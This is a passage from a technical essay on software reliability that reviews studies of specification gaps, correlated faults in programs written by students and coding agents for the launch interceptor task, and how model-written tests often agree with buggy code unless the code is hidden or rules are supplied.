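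Participants had to write at least five tests and confirm that their program passed them before submitting it, but only one of the 72 programs also passed all the hidden tests. People who had written no specification overestimated their pass rate on the hidden tests by about 23 percentage points, while those who had used the detailed template underestimated theirs by about 22 points. Having to list what could go wrong seems to have made the template users more cautious, although their programs were better.

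The researchers based the hidden tests on the task descriptions and on "plausible domain rules", so a program may have failed some of them by following a different reasonable rule. But this can't explain most of the failures on invariants, because the group with the detailed template had the same task descriptions and no extra facts, yet failed only 31% of these tests. People could evidently work out many of the missing rules when the template asked for them, but without it, they and the model usually got them wrong.

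It is harder to tell how often the model filled a gap in the same wrong way for different people. Onagh and Nayebi recorded which tests each program failed, but not whether two programs gave the same wrong output, so their figures allow only a rough estimate. If programs fail 93% of the tests of invariants, two programs for the same task must both fail such a test at least 85% of the time on average. In the resource task the answer is yes or no, so two programs that both return a wrong answer return the same one. Comparing two failing programs would therefore reveal the error only if one had crashed or returned something other than yes or no. In the meeting task, two wrong lists of times could differ.

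All the participants used the same model, so these results can't show whether the gaps came from the model or from the difficulty of the tasks. Two people working without a model might have left the same gaps.

### What a second specification can reveal

A second specification is useful when the requirement has more than one plausible reading and its two authors choose differently. Suppose that each reader independently chooses one reading with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. The chance that two readers disagree is:

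```
P(disagree) = 2q(1 − q)
```

When a passage can be read in two ways, two independent readers disagree at most 50% of the time, and only if the readings are equally tempting. If three quarters of readers choose the same one, as with the most widespread fault in the NASA programs, two readers disagree 37.5% of the time, and a group of five has some disagreement 76% of the time. If 95% choose the same one, two readers disagree less than 10% of the time. An ambiguity that nearly everyone resolves the same way is therefore hard to find by adding readers, and it is harmful if their choice is wrong.

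When two specifications differ, comparing them raises a specific question but can't answer it. The majority reading can't settle it either, since most of the NASA teams misread the passage about failed sensors. Someone has to ask the customer or find out how the sensors work.

A second specification doesn't help if both authors worked from a source that omits a fact or gets it wrong, and both fill the gap the same way or copy the same error. The correction then has to come from outside the document, as with the shop owner's mistyped amount or a false assumption about the zoo's turnstile.

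Bishop makes this point about N-version programming in general. Several teams reading one document can reveal its inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions, but if the requirement itself is wrong, the result is "high conformity to the wrong specification". He suggests that critical systems might do better with diversity at a higher level, using protective systems that perform different functions. For example, one system could shut a reactor down when its power is too high, and another when its temperature is too high. If the engineers have set the power limit wrongly, the second system might still act in time because its requirement is based on temperature.

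## The experiment repeated with coding agents

In June 2026, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus published *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, which repeated the launch interceptor experiment with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model combined with software, called a harness, that lets it edit files, run programs and correct its own work. The agents worked from the specification that Knight and Leveson had cleaned up for their students, so the experiment mostly tests how often agents make the same mistake when the specification is sound.

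### What the researchers kept and what they changed

The agents received the 1986 specification word for word, along with fifteen sample inputs and outputs, the function for comparing real numbers, and a short instruction about formats. The researchers did not suggest an algorithm or supply skeleton code. They reused the original acceptance test, main test of a million random inputs, definition of a failure, and statistical test for independence.

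This time, coding agents wrote the different versions of the program instead of people. Five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) ran 23 models between them, and each model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. The researchers also used a new oracle, a Python reference program that they checked with 82 unit tests.

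Forty-eight of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance test. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 never produced the required program, 5 crashed immediately, and 4 ran but gave a wrong result. Few of these failures can therefore have come from misunderstanding the task. Shape of Code points out that the rejected agents had no chance to fix their code.

The random inputs differed from those of 1986, which makes it hard to compare agents with students. In the original experiment, the coordinates of the radar points lay between −40 and 40, rounded to the nearest tenth, and Knight notes that their distribution was not uniform. In 2026 they were uniformly distributed between −100 and 100. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) reran four of the agents' programs on points that tended to lie closer together. For three of the programs, the failure rate rose by a factor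 of up to 3.9 as the average distance between two points fell from 104 to 73. Changing the random seed made a difference of only 10 to 20%. The agents' versions failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million and the students' on 702, but the difference in inputs alone could explain a gap of that size.

### How often the agents' versions failed together

Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, about 29 standard deviations above the 115 expected if failures were independent.

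Ron and colleagues give the failure counts only in bands, but their summary figures fit this set of counts:

| Failures in a million inputs | Versions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 419 | 16 |
| 435 | 1 |
| 969 | 1 |
| 10,469 | 1 |

The table is derived, not published. It reproduces the published average of 387.44 and 95th and 99th percentiles. It also accounts for the 121 pairs of versions that failed on exactly the same inputs in the pairwise comparison. Sixteen versions with identical failures form 120 pairs, and the two versions with ten failures apiece form the remaining pair.

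The published correlations also fit only if the versions with 969 and 10,469 failures failed on the same 419 inputs, as well as others of their own. So 18 of the 48 versions failed together on one set of 419 inputs. In 1986, no more than eight of the 27 versions failed on any one input. The other matching pair failed on ten more inputs, which brings the total to 429.

Changing the language or the agent did little to prevent this. Of the 121 matching pairs, 81 were in different languages and 87 came from different agents. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, the failures were identical in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% from different agents. OpenAI Codex was the exception, since none of its 11 admitted versions failed.

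The table implies that when one of the agents' versions failed, another randomly chosen version had about a 15% chance of failing on the same input, compared with 1.8% for the students' versions. This is a better measure of independence than the headline ratio of observed coincident failures to the number independence predicts, which was 3.7 for the agents and ten for the students in 1986. The agents' ratio is low partly because their worst version failed so often that its failures would coincide with others fairly often by chance, which raises the prediction. Without that version, the prediction drops to about 31, while the observed number stays at 429. The ratio also counts an input once whether 2 versions fail on it or 18.

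Within a single language, the excess was even larger. Ron and colleagues report 419 coincident failures for Pascal, compared with the 2.7 that independence predicts. Shape of Code gives 426 and 6 for the same experiment, a difference too small to matter here.

### The smallest circle around three points

Most of the shared failures involved two of the fifteen launch conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Condition 9 is true if three points at set intervals in the list "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius. Condition 14 requires the same, plus three points that fit inside a circle of a second radius.

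A program can decide whether three points fit in a circle of a given radius by finding the smallest circle that contains them and comparing its radius with the given one. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. The two circles are the same if every angle of the triangle is less than 90 degrees. If one angle is greater than 90 degrees, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circle through the three points is larger.

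Take the points (0,0), (8,0) and (4,2). The sides of the triangle are 8, √20 and √20, and its area is 8. The radius of the circle through three points is the product of the sides divided by four times the area:

```
circle through all three points    8 × √20 × √20 / (4 × 8) = 5
smallest circle containing them    8 / 2                   = 4
```

The smallest circle has its centre at (4,0). The first two points are on its edge, and the third is inside, 2 from the centre. If the given radius is 4.5, the three points fit. A program with the fault compares 5 with 4.5, treats the points as not fitting, and can wrongly report condition 9 as true.

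The mistake is easy to miss in testing. If the third point moves up to (4,8), every angle is less than 90 degrees, the circle through the points again has a radius of 5, and no smaller circle contains them, so a test on that triangle passes. If the third point moves down to (4,0.1), the three points are nearly in line and still fit in a circle of radius 4, but the circle through them has a radius of about 80.

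*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reproduces the faulty function from a Pascal version that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. The function first checks that no two of the three points are further apart than the diameter of the given circle. For a triangle with an angle over 90 degrees, this check is enough. In the example, the longest side is 8 and the diameter is 9, so the points fit. But the function then computes the circle through the three points and rejects them.

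People have made the same mistake with the same specification. ORA's *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994) reports a research company's attempt to verify student code from Syracuse University. The students' program used the circle through the three points, whatever the shape of the triangle.

ORA's work also suggests how a formal specification could catch this fault. ORA defined "fits in a circle of radius r" as meaning that some point lies within a distance r of all three points. This definition follows the wording of the requirement and contains no formula for a radius, so its author doesn't have to remember to handle wide angles separately. A computer can't evaluate the definition directly, because there are infinitely many possible centres, so someone has to prove that the program's formula agrees with it. For the faulty code, that proof fails on triangles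 with an angle over 90 degrees. But if the specification writer defines the radius by the formula for the circle through three points, the specification will contain the same mistake as the agents' code, and the verifier will accept that code.

The requirement did not cause this fault. If the three points fit inside a circle of radius 4, they clearly also fit inside one of radius 4.5. The introduction to the 2026 paper traces most errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the paper's own analysis describes the circle fault as an incorrect shortcut. The passage is difficult but not ambiguous. In this respect the fault resembles the students' failure to recognise some straight lines.

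It is unclear why the Rust versions failed only on conditions 9 and 14, since condition 2 applies the same test to consecutive points in the list. A program that used one faulty function for all three conditions should sometimes fail on condition 2 as well. Perhaps the error usually didn't change the result for condition 2. That condition covers more sets of three points, so it is more likely that at least one set really doesn't fit, which makes the condition true anyway.

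The remaining faults were less common. In one, a program had to find the distance from a point to "the line joining" two others, but measured to the segment between those two instead of to the infinite line. For a line through (0,0) and (4,0) and a point at (7,1), the distance is 1 to the infinite line and about 3.2 to the segment. Ron and colleagues class this as an implementation error. It is closer to a misreading than the circle fault is, because in everyday English a line joining two points ends at those points.

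### Two ways to measure an angle

The specification contained one real ambiguity. Conditions 3 and 10 concern the angle that three points form, and are true if the angle is less than π − ε or greater than π + ε, where ε is a number in the input. The glossary in Knight and Leveson allows programmers to measure the angle clockwise or counterclockwise, and explains that the conditions are defined so that either direction works.

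In exact arithmetic, that is correct. An angle of a in one direction is 2π − a in the other, and a is below π − ε exactly when 2π − a is above π + ε. But the specification also requires programs to compare real numbers by their six most significant digits only. Six digits show finer differences between small numbers than between large ones. With ε = 3.1, an angle very close to the threshold gives two answers:

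| | Angle | Threshold | Comparison to six digits | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 0.0415920 | π − ε = 0.0415927 | smaller | true |
| Other direction | 6.2415933 | π + ε = 6.2415927 | equal | false |

The 2026 reference program measures the smaller angle, as in the first row. The failing versions from Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the larger angle, as in the second row, and the experiment counted their different answers as failures. These are probably the two versions with ten failures each. Both methods follow the document, so if the reference program had used the larger angle, the experiment would have counted these versions as right and many others as wrong.

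This is a defect in the specification, because the glossary tells programmers that a choice makes no difference when it occasionally does. But it accounts for very little of the result. Even if the angle explains the ten inputs that the two versions share, the other 419 coincident failures remain.

Marginal cases like this one affect any experiment that compares numerical programs. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that when versions base decisions on comparing numbers of limited precision, nobody can guarantee that they will decide consistently. ORA used a similar argument to criticise the 1986 experiment, which treated every disagreement with the gold program as a fault. ORA also doubted that comparing the cosines of angles, rather than the angles themselves, was a mistake. A program has to compute the cosine before it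 can find the angle, and ORA saw no reason why the conversion should make the comparison more accurate.

ORA proposed a better test. The experimenter runs the reference program several times, changing the numbers by small random amounts before each comparison, and accepts a version's result if it matches any of the reference program's results. This test would probably accept both ways of measuring the angle when the angle is this close to the threshold. It would still reject the circle fault in the worked example, because a small change can't turn a radius of 4 into one of 5.

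### What voting gained

To measure the benefit of voting, Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions. A group failed on an input if at least two of its members did. Groups failed on an average of 131 inputs in a million, compared with 387 for single versions. Of the groups, 11,844 (68%) had no failures, compared with 56% of single versions. The researchers concluded that N-version programming with coding agents is useful even though the versions don't fail independently.

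Most of the fall in the average is due to a single version. The second column below is a derivation from the reconstructed failure counts:

| Average failures in a million inputs | All 48 versions | Without the worst version |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 387 | 173 |
| Group of three | 131 | 123 |

The one version with 10,469 failures raises the average for single versions from 173 to 387. Nearly all of those failures were on inputs where no other version failed, so the other two members of a group outvoted it. Voting cuts the average by 256 failures with that version included, but by only 50 without it, so about four fifths of the improvement comes from removing the effect of one bad program. This benefits anyone who might otherwise have chosen that program, since the worst group failed on only 419 inputs, but it doesn't show that voting improves much on an ordinary version.

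The failing groups can also be identified almost exactly. Subtracting the 11,844 groups without failures from 17,296 leaves 5,452. If 18 versions fail on the same 419 inputs, a group fails on those inputs whenever it contains at least two of the 18. Another 46 groups contain both of the versions that share ten failures. Counting the groups gives:

```
two of the 18 and one other version     153 × 30 = 4,590
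three of the 18                                      816
both versions with ten failures           1 × 46 =    46
total                                              5,452
```

This derivation matches the published number exactly. Seventeen of the 18 versions are also among the 18 that the researchers place in the middle band, with between 100 and 1,000 failures. The band also includes the version with 435 failures, which failed on other inputs, but not the worst version, which failed on the shared ones. Since both sets have 18 versions, the number of groups with at least two members from the band is also 5,406, though they aren't all the same groups.

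On each of the 419 inputs, 18 of the 48 versions are wrong, so a single version has a 37.5% chance of being wrong. A majority vote of three versions is wrong in 31% of groups. This rate falls slowly as groups grow, to 27% with five versions and 16% with eleven. If all 48 voted, the correct versions would win by 30 to 18. If the failures had been independent, an average group of three would have failed on only about one input in three million, instead of 131 in one million.

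Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 19 for the students' programs and 3 for the agents'. In 1986, a shared fault affected at most four of the 27 versions, so a voting group seldom contained two versions with the same fault. Among the agents' programs, 18 of the 48 shared a fault, so this happened often.

Comparing outputs is more useful than voting on them, as it was for the most widespread fault in the NASA programs. On any of the 419 inputs, 72% of the groups of three contain both correct and faulty versions, and only 5% contain three faulty ones. A developer who investigated the disagreements before release would have a good chance of finding the circle fault in most groups, and could then correct it in every version.

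Choosing a better agent would also have helped more than voting among all of them. None of the 11 versions from Codex failed in a million inputs. But nobody could have identified those versions from the acceptance test, because all 48 versions had passed it.

### Limits of a single, well-known task

Each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. Ron and colleagues expect that regenerating the programs would change the exact failure counts. Without repeated attempts, we also can't tell whether an agent always makes the circle mistake or makes it about a third of the time. The difference matters to anyone hoping to find the fault by asking the same agent for a second program. Newer models have also replaced those in the sample, which were available in the first half of 2026.

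Every program was written for the same task, and three of the task's fifteen conditions involve the same geometric question, so one common mistake about circles had an unusually large effect. A different specification might have no such trap, or several. The experiment also can't show how often agents misunderstand what someone wants, because the researchers treated the specification as correct and judged the programs against their own implementation of it.

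The agents were also less independent than they appear. Several models came from the same companies, and OpenCode and Gemini both ran models made by Google. Ron and colleagues list shared training data and overlapping model families among the main reasons failures might be related. The launch interceptor specification has been public since 1986, and programmers have written solutions to it in several studies, so the models' training data may have included the task or code for it. Correct solutions in that data could have made the models' programs more reliable, but a solution that used the wrong circle could have spread the fault to programs in all three languages.

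Copying is unlikely to explain the students' shared faults, but it could explain the agents'. The agents may instead have used the circle through three points simply because it is the most obvious formula. The Syracuse program shows that people make the same mistake, but not which explanation applies to the models. An experiment with a new, unpublished specification of equal difficulty would help to distinguish between the two.

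## Tests written by the model that wrote the code

In the launch interceptor experiments, the researchers supplied the acceptance tests, but developers who use a language model often ask it to write both the program and the tests, and accept the program when the tests pass. Tests are a partial specification, so the same model writes both the specification and the code.

A test consists of an input and an expected result, and either can let a fault through. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, separate triggering a fault from detecting it:

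```
triggered:  faulty program's output ≠ correct program's output
detected:   triggered, and faulty program's output ≠ expected result
```

Here are four possible tests of the faulty shipping function, which ignores discounts:

| Order | Expected fee | Faulty code | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40, no discount | $6 | passes | passes |
| $60, $15 discount | $6 | fails | passes |
| $60, $15 discount | $0 | passes | fails |
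| $60, $15 discount | $51 | fails | fails |

The $40 order doesn't trigger the fault. The discounted order does, but a test that expects $0 doesn't detect it. In the last row, the test-writer has mistaken the fee for the whole bill. By the definition above, that test detects the fault, although its expected result is wrong too. Some researchers use a stricter definition, in which the test must also pass on a correct program.

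### Hiding the code from the test-writer

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing the code affects the tests a model writes. To collect faults made by the models themselves, they had five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) write ten programs for each of the Python tasks in three public benchmarks. Each task came with a reference program and a set of tests. The researchers discarded programs that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. From the remaining faulty programs for each task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

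The models then wrote tests for these programs under different conditions. In one, the model started a new conversation and saw only the task description. In another, it continued the conversation in which it had written the program, as a developer's coding assistant normally would. By the stricter definition, the tests detected about 25% of the faults in the new conversation and 14% in the continued one. All five models did worse in the continued conversation, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

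Showing the model the code in a new conversation did about as much harm, lowering the detection rate by an average of 13 points when the model also had the task description and 15 when it had only the code. The difference between those figures is not statistically significant, so the description hardly helped once the model had the code. The similar results for new and continued conversations suggest that having the code in view causes the problem, and that it matters little whether the model wrote it earlier in the same conversation.

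Konstantinou and colleagues also tried three common prompting techniques while showing the model the code. The model summarised the code first, reasoned step by step about the expected behaviour, or answered questions designed to reveal mistakes in its draft tests. The fault detection rate was still 13 to 16 points lower than for tests written from the description alone. With the self-checking questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults.

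The researchers call the arrangement with a separate conversation "test-driven", after the practice of writing tests before code. But they varied whether the test-writer could see the code, so their result supports separating the two tasks more than doing them in a particular order. If a model writes the tests first and the code later in the same conversation, the code can't introduce mistakes into the tests, but a mistake in the tests could spread to the code. The experiment didn't measure how often that happens.

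Hiding the code helped even when the description was poor. On one benchmark, the researchers deliberately weakened the task descriptions, and tests written from these descriptions alone still detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written with the code in view. However, the tasks were short introductory exercises, and a model can often guess what is missing from a familiar exercise. It would have more trouble guessing a business rule, such as a shop owner's policy on discounts.

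### Why most faults escape anyway

Even with the code hidden, the tests missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had chosen the hardest fault for each task. Most faults in model-written code are easier to find. Hamidi and colleagues collected 73,785 faulty programs from the same five models, and half of those programs failed at least a third of the available tests.

The misses can have several causes. The model may never have tried an input that triggers the fault. It may have tried one and expected the same wrong result that the program gave, either because it misread the description in the same way or because it made the same slip again. Or it may have expected a different wrong result. Konstantinou and colleagues don't say how many misses had each cause, so the 75% is not a rate of shared misreadings.

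In their figures, tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults but still detected the most. Models that saw the code therefore still tried useful inputs, but seeing the code made them write down the wrong expected results for those inputs.

Hamidi and colleagues found a much wider gap between triggering and detection. They used 6,066 hard faults, each exposed by fewer than a quarter of the available tests. On average, the models' tests triggered between 32% and 39% of these faults, depending on how the researchers selected the tests, but detected only 1 to 2%. If the researchers applied their definition as written, the tests' expected results matched the faulty output for more than 90% of the triggered faults.

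The detection rate may be this low partly because of the tool used to generate the tests. Both studies used LLM-Plain, a program that has a model write tests and then revise the ones that don't work. Konstantinou and colleagues changed it so that the model revised only tests that didn't compile, while Hamidi and colleagues kept the default settings. If the default also has the model revise tests that fail when they run, it removes disagreements between the tests and the code that could reveal a fault.

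Hamidi and colleagues then hid the code, gave the model the inputs that had triggered faults, and asked it to work out the expected results from the task description. For one group of tests, the detection rate rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points. In the best case, GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 1% to 29%, although its inputs had triggered 77% of the faults. For the other two groups, the rate didn't change. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the inputs staying the same, but that can't be right, because detection also depends on the expected results. The improvement is therefore uncertain. Even if it is real, the model still missed many faults with the code hidden, and copying from the code can't explain those misses.

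Developers often judge tests by coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. Coverage is a poor guide when the code may be faulty, because a test can run every line of a faulty program and still have the faulty output as its expected result. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, found that coverage was only weakly related to whether tests written from faulty code detected the fault. When models wrote tests from correct code, the models whose tests covered more branches detected more faults (correlation of 0.86 across 13 model configurations).

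### When tests agree with a real bug

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), by the same three researchers, directly measured how often tests repeat a fault. The study used 318 faulty methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects, together with the developers' later fixes. Eleven models, two of them with reasoning both on and off, wrote tests for each method, given the method itself, its signature and parts of the surrounding code.

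The `equals` method should return true when two pieces of text match, even if the program stores them as different types. The faulty version returned false for two copies of "abc" stored as different types. A model shown this version wrote a test requiring false, while a model shown the fixed version wrote one requiring true.

Zhao and colleagues call a test misguided if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the fixed one, and effective if it does the reverse. Of the tests written with the faulty code in view, 3.84% were misguided and 2.98% were effective. Of those written with the fixed code in view, 0.46% were misguided and 8.51% were effective. These rates are low because most inputs don't trigger the bug. Over 90% of the tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the fixed code.

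Looking only at the tests that distinguish the two versions is more informative. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of those tests that matched the buggy behavior. A docstring is a short description of what a method does.

| What the test-writer saw | Misguided | Effective | Share agreeing with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 56% |
| Faulty code and a docstring | 3.80% | 3.17% | 55% |
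| Neither code nor docstring | 1.62% | 2.52% | 39% |
| Docstring only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 37% |
| Docstring written after looking for bugs | 1.91% | 4.98% | 28% |
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% | 5% |

The third row helps distinguish copying a bug from making the same mistake without seeing it. These models saw neither the faulty method nor a description of it, yet 39% of their distinguishing tests required the wrong result that a human programmer's code had produced. Showing them the code raised the share to 56%. Some of the 39% may come from hints in the surrounding code, and some from chance, since a guess at what a true-or-false method should return has an even chance of matching the buggy result. Still, hiding the code doesn't make the test-writer's errors independent of the programmer's.

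A model can get correct results by copying correct code, so the last row doesn't show that the models understood the methods better when they saw the fixed code. The models that wrote the most effective tests from fixed code also tended to write the most misguided tests from faulty code. A model that is good at working out what code does will describe its behaviour accurately even when that behaviour is wrong.

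### Replacing the code with a description

The docstrings in the table were a proposed remedy. The model reads the code and writes a docstring for it, then writes tests from the docstring without the code. In the stronger version, it looks for logical mistakes and missing checks before describing how the corrected method should behave. On average, the tests exposed the bug in 45 of the 318 methods when the model wrote them from the code, in 73 with the simple docstring and in 87 with the stronger version.

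Removing the code was essential. Placing a docstring next to the code made almost no difference, and neither did asking the model to look for bugs and then write tests with the code still in view. The latter produced 3.85% misguided tests and 3.06% effective tests.

A docstring written from buggy code can preserve the bug. One of the researchers and an outside programmer checked all the docstrings that two of the models wrote with the stronger method. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 318 docstrings, 48 preserved the bug, 198 described the correct behaviour and 72 did neither. Qwen3-Coder-Plus preserved the bug in 66 and described the correct behaviour in 151. Gemini wrote misguided tests for half of the methods whose docstrings preserved the bug, compared with 7% of those whose docstrings were correct.

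But even Gemini's correct docstrings led to tests that exposed the bug in only 80 of 198 methods. For the other 118, the model presumably chose inputs that didn't trigger the bug, worked out the wrong expected results or wrote tests that didn't run.

A model can recover the right behaviour from faulty code when the method's name or ordinary practice makes the intent clear. A programmer can guess what `equals` should do, and knows that text inserted into a web page needs its special characters escaped. But nothing in the free shipping code indicates that the owner meant the total after discounts.

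The models may also have seen these bugs and their fixes in training, since Defects4J is public. Zhao and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the docstrings paraphrase the code and the results got better instead of worse. Their argument isn't conclusive, because a model could also use a remembered fix when it writes the docstring.

Most failing tests still had the wrong expected result. With the faulty code in view, about 16% of tests failed on both versions and 3% were effective, so only about 15% of the tests that failed on the faulty code correctly detected the bug. With the stronger docstrings, that share rose to about 22%.

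### Giving the test-writer the rules

A description recovered from code or a short request can't reliably supply rules that nobody wrote down. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) tests what happens when the test-writer gets such rules from an outside source.

In each task, a model called the coder wrote a small Python function from a short request. The researchers also had a list of rules for each task, which the coder never saw. For example, the function `clamp` limits a number to a range, and one of its rules was that it must raise an error if the lower limit is above the upper one.

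Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the tests without seeing the code. In one condition it had only the request and a reminder to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other it had the request and the rules, and wrote one test per rule. Both conditions used the same number of tests. The coder then tried to repair any program that failed, and a hidden set of tests that covered more than the rules determined whether the final program counted as correct.

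With three Claude models as coders, 62% of the final programs on the eight main tasks were correct when the test-writer had no rules and 100% when it had them, a gain of 38 percentage points. In a 12-task version where one model did all the work, the gain was 28 points for GPT-5.3-codex and 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Haeri and Ghelichi compared several versions on 30 faulty programs:

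| Instructions to the test-writer | Faulty programs detected |
|---|---|
| No rules; break the task into behaviours and test each | 2 of 30 |
| No rules; cover invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| The rules in one paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The rules as a list, with one test for each | 30 of 30 |

They conclude that the content of the rules matters much more than the list format, and the small increase from 27 to 30 detections supports this. The increase from 2 to 27 exaggerates the benefit of the rules, because the planning prompt didn't mention invalid inputs. Compared with the prompt that did mention them, the rules added 9 to 12 detections. The sample is also narrow, since all 30 programs came from five of the eight tasks. In the main study, the final programs were correct more often with the rules on nine of 18 tasks and equally often on the other nine.

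Supplying the rules helped more than writing more tests without them. For six further tasks, the researchers took the edge cases from published standards and common library conventions, such as the formats for internet addresses and ISBNs. One set of tests written without the rules detected 9 of 29 faulty programs. Two sets combined detected 15, and so did eight. If each set had independently had a 31% chance of detecting each faulty program, eight sets would have detected about 27 or 28. The faults that all eight sets missed included accepting an internet address with a leading zero in one of its numbers. A single set written with the rules detected all 29 faulty programs.

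The rules also reduced false alarms. On three tasks with less obvious behaviour, tests written without the rules rejected correct programs in 33% of checks, while tests written with them rejected none. For example, one function converts a positive number to a spreadsheet column name. Without the rules, the model's tests required an error for zero, but the reference program returned an empty string. On functions from Python's standard library, where the library's own behaviour counted as correct, the false-alarm rate was 68% without the rules and 0% with them.

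A wrong test does more damage when a model uses it to repair code. One task was to write a duration as text, leaving out units that are zero. A test-writer without that rule expected "1h 0m 0s" instead of the correct "1h", and the coder changed its program to match, so the code and the tests agreed on a wrong answer. None of the final programs for this task were correct.

An appendix reports that the test-writer, working without the rules, detected 7 of 24 faulty programs when it couldn't see the code and none when it could. With the rules, it detected all 24 whether or not it could see the code. The students in the self-check study had likewise decided what the requirements meant before they saw the programs.

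### Added information and independence

The 38-point gain does not measure independence alone, because the test-writer had rules that the coder never saw. A request to limit a number to a range, for example, does not specify what should happen when the lower limit is above the upper one. The function could raise an error, swap the limits or return one of them. A coder whose function returned a number broke a rule it had not been given. Giving the coder the rules as well would have helped separate the two effects, but the coder starts from the request alone in every condition that Haeri and Ghelichi describe.

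The paper also addresses a related objection, that the rules gave away the hidden tests. It argues that the hidden tests were broader than the rules, and that on four other tasks only 61% of the final programs were correct with the rules, compared with 25% without them. This shows that the rules and the hidden tests were not the same, but the gain could still have come mostly from the extra information the rules provided.

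Another of their experiments fits that explanation. They repeated the comparison on 24 tasks from HumanEval+, one of the public benchmarks that Konstantinou and colleagues used. Its task descriptions are detailed and include worked examples. Haeri and Ghelichi took the rules from those descriptions, so the rules gave the test-writer no information that the coder didn't also have. Only 22 of 360 programs were faulty, and the tests detected 13 of them with the rules and 14 without. Haeri and Ghelichi attribute the lack of improvement to the kind of fault, since most were ordinary logic mistakes rather than missing input checks. Both explanations may be right, and there were too few faults to distinguish between them.

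Missing input checks are also a problem outside these tasks. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) examined 86,726 model-written programs with compilation or runtime errors and found that such code often omits basic input validation. But whether a missing check is a fault can depend on what the users want, and in those cases reminding a test-writer to look for missing checks is not enough.

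### Who supplies the rules

If a model could write the rules itself, nobody would have to supply them. Haeri and Ghelichi asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to list rules from the request alone and then write tests from that list. These tests detected 47% of the faulty programs but none of the faulty `clamp` functions. The model had written a rule for equal limits, but not one for a lower limit above the upper one.

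When the researchers asked the model to concentrate on errors and boundaries, detection rose to 100%, but the tests now rejected correct programs in 33% of checks. For a function that reads Roman numerals, the model treated lower-case letters as invalid, although the researchers' rules allowed them. It had listed the right kinds of case to test but had to guess the expected results.

In this experiment, however, the test-writer detected every faulty program even without rules, and raised no false alarms. The same model had detected only 18 of the same 30 programs in the main study. The researchers had switched to a different service for running the models, but they don't explain the change. The model's own rules were therefore worse than no rules in this experiment, and the benefit of human-written rules evidently depends a lot on the setup. Through the new service, Claude Opus 4.8 detected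 50% of the faulty programs without the human-written rules and 100% with them. For GPT-5.5, detection rose only from 93% to 100%, but false alarms fell from 56% to none.

Haeri and Ghelichi estimate that a person would have to add or correct only five rules in the model's draft, out of 38 for the eight main tasks. All five concerned errors or boundaries. Such rules were also the most useful to have first. When the test-writer received the rules for invalid inputs before the others, its tests detected 70% of the faulty programs with one rule per task. In the original order, they detected only 30% with half of the rules.

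The hard part is knowing what the rules should be. Haeri and Ghelichi suggest taking them from published standards, library documentation or an organisation's own policy on invalid input. When they removed the rules about invalid inputs, detection fell from 30 programs to 6. Adding a wrong rule that counted the fault as correct behaviour didn't reduce detection, but only because the correct rule was still on the list.

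They did not try replacing a correct rule with a wrong one, which is what a shared misreading would do. If someone misreads the shop owner's request as "shipping is free when the subtotal is over $50", a test-writer who follows that rule will write tests that the faulty code passes, even without seeing the code. Whoever supplies the rule has to ask the owner what she would charge to ship a $60 order with a $15 discount.

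## Formal specifications written by language models

Asking the owner about every rule takes time, so researchers have looked for ways to check a program without asking her. One way is to accept the program only if its code, a formal specification and a plain description all agree. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) proposed a strict version of this check, and it is still the strongest case for treating agreement as evidence that a program is correct.

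### Six checks on three documents

Clover takes a program, its contract and its docstring. One of its examples, rewritten here with different names, finds the largest number in an array:

```
// Finds the largest number in a non-empty list of numbers.
method Largest(numbers: array<int>) returns (top: int)
  requires numbers.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < numbers.Length ==> numbers[i] <= top
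  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < numbers.Length && numbers[i] == top
```

The `forall` line requires `top` to be at least as large as every element, and the `exists` line requires `top` to be one of the elements. Dafny first tries to prove that the code satisfies this contract. In the other five checks, GPT-4 sees one of the three documents and has to rebuild another from it:

| GPT-4 sees | GPT-4 writes | The check passes if |
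|---|---|---|
| Contract | New code | Both programs give the same outputs on five inputs |
| Docstring | New code | Both programs give the same outputs on five inputs |
| Docstring | New contract | Dafny proves the two contracts equivalent |
| Contract | New docstring | GPT-4, asked separately, judges that the two docstrings mean the same |
| Code | New docstring | GPT-4, asked separately, judges that the two docstrings mean the same |

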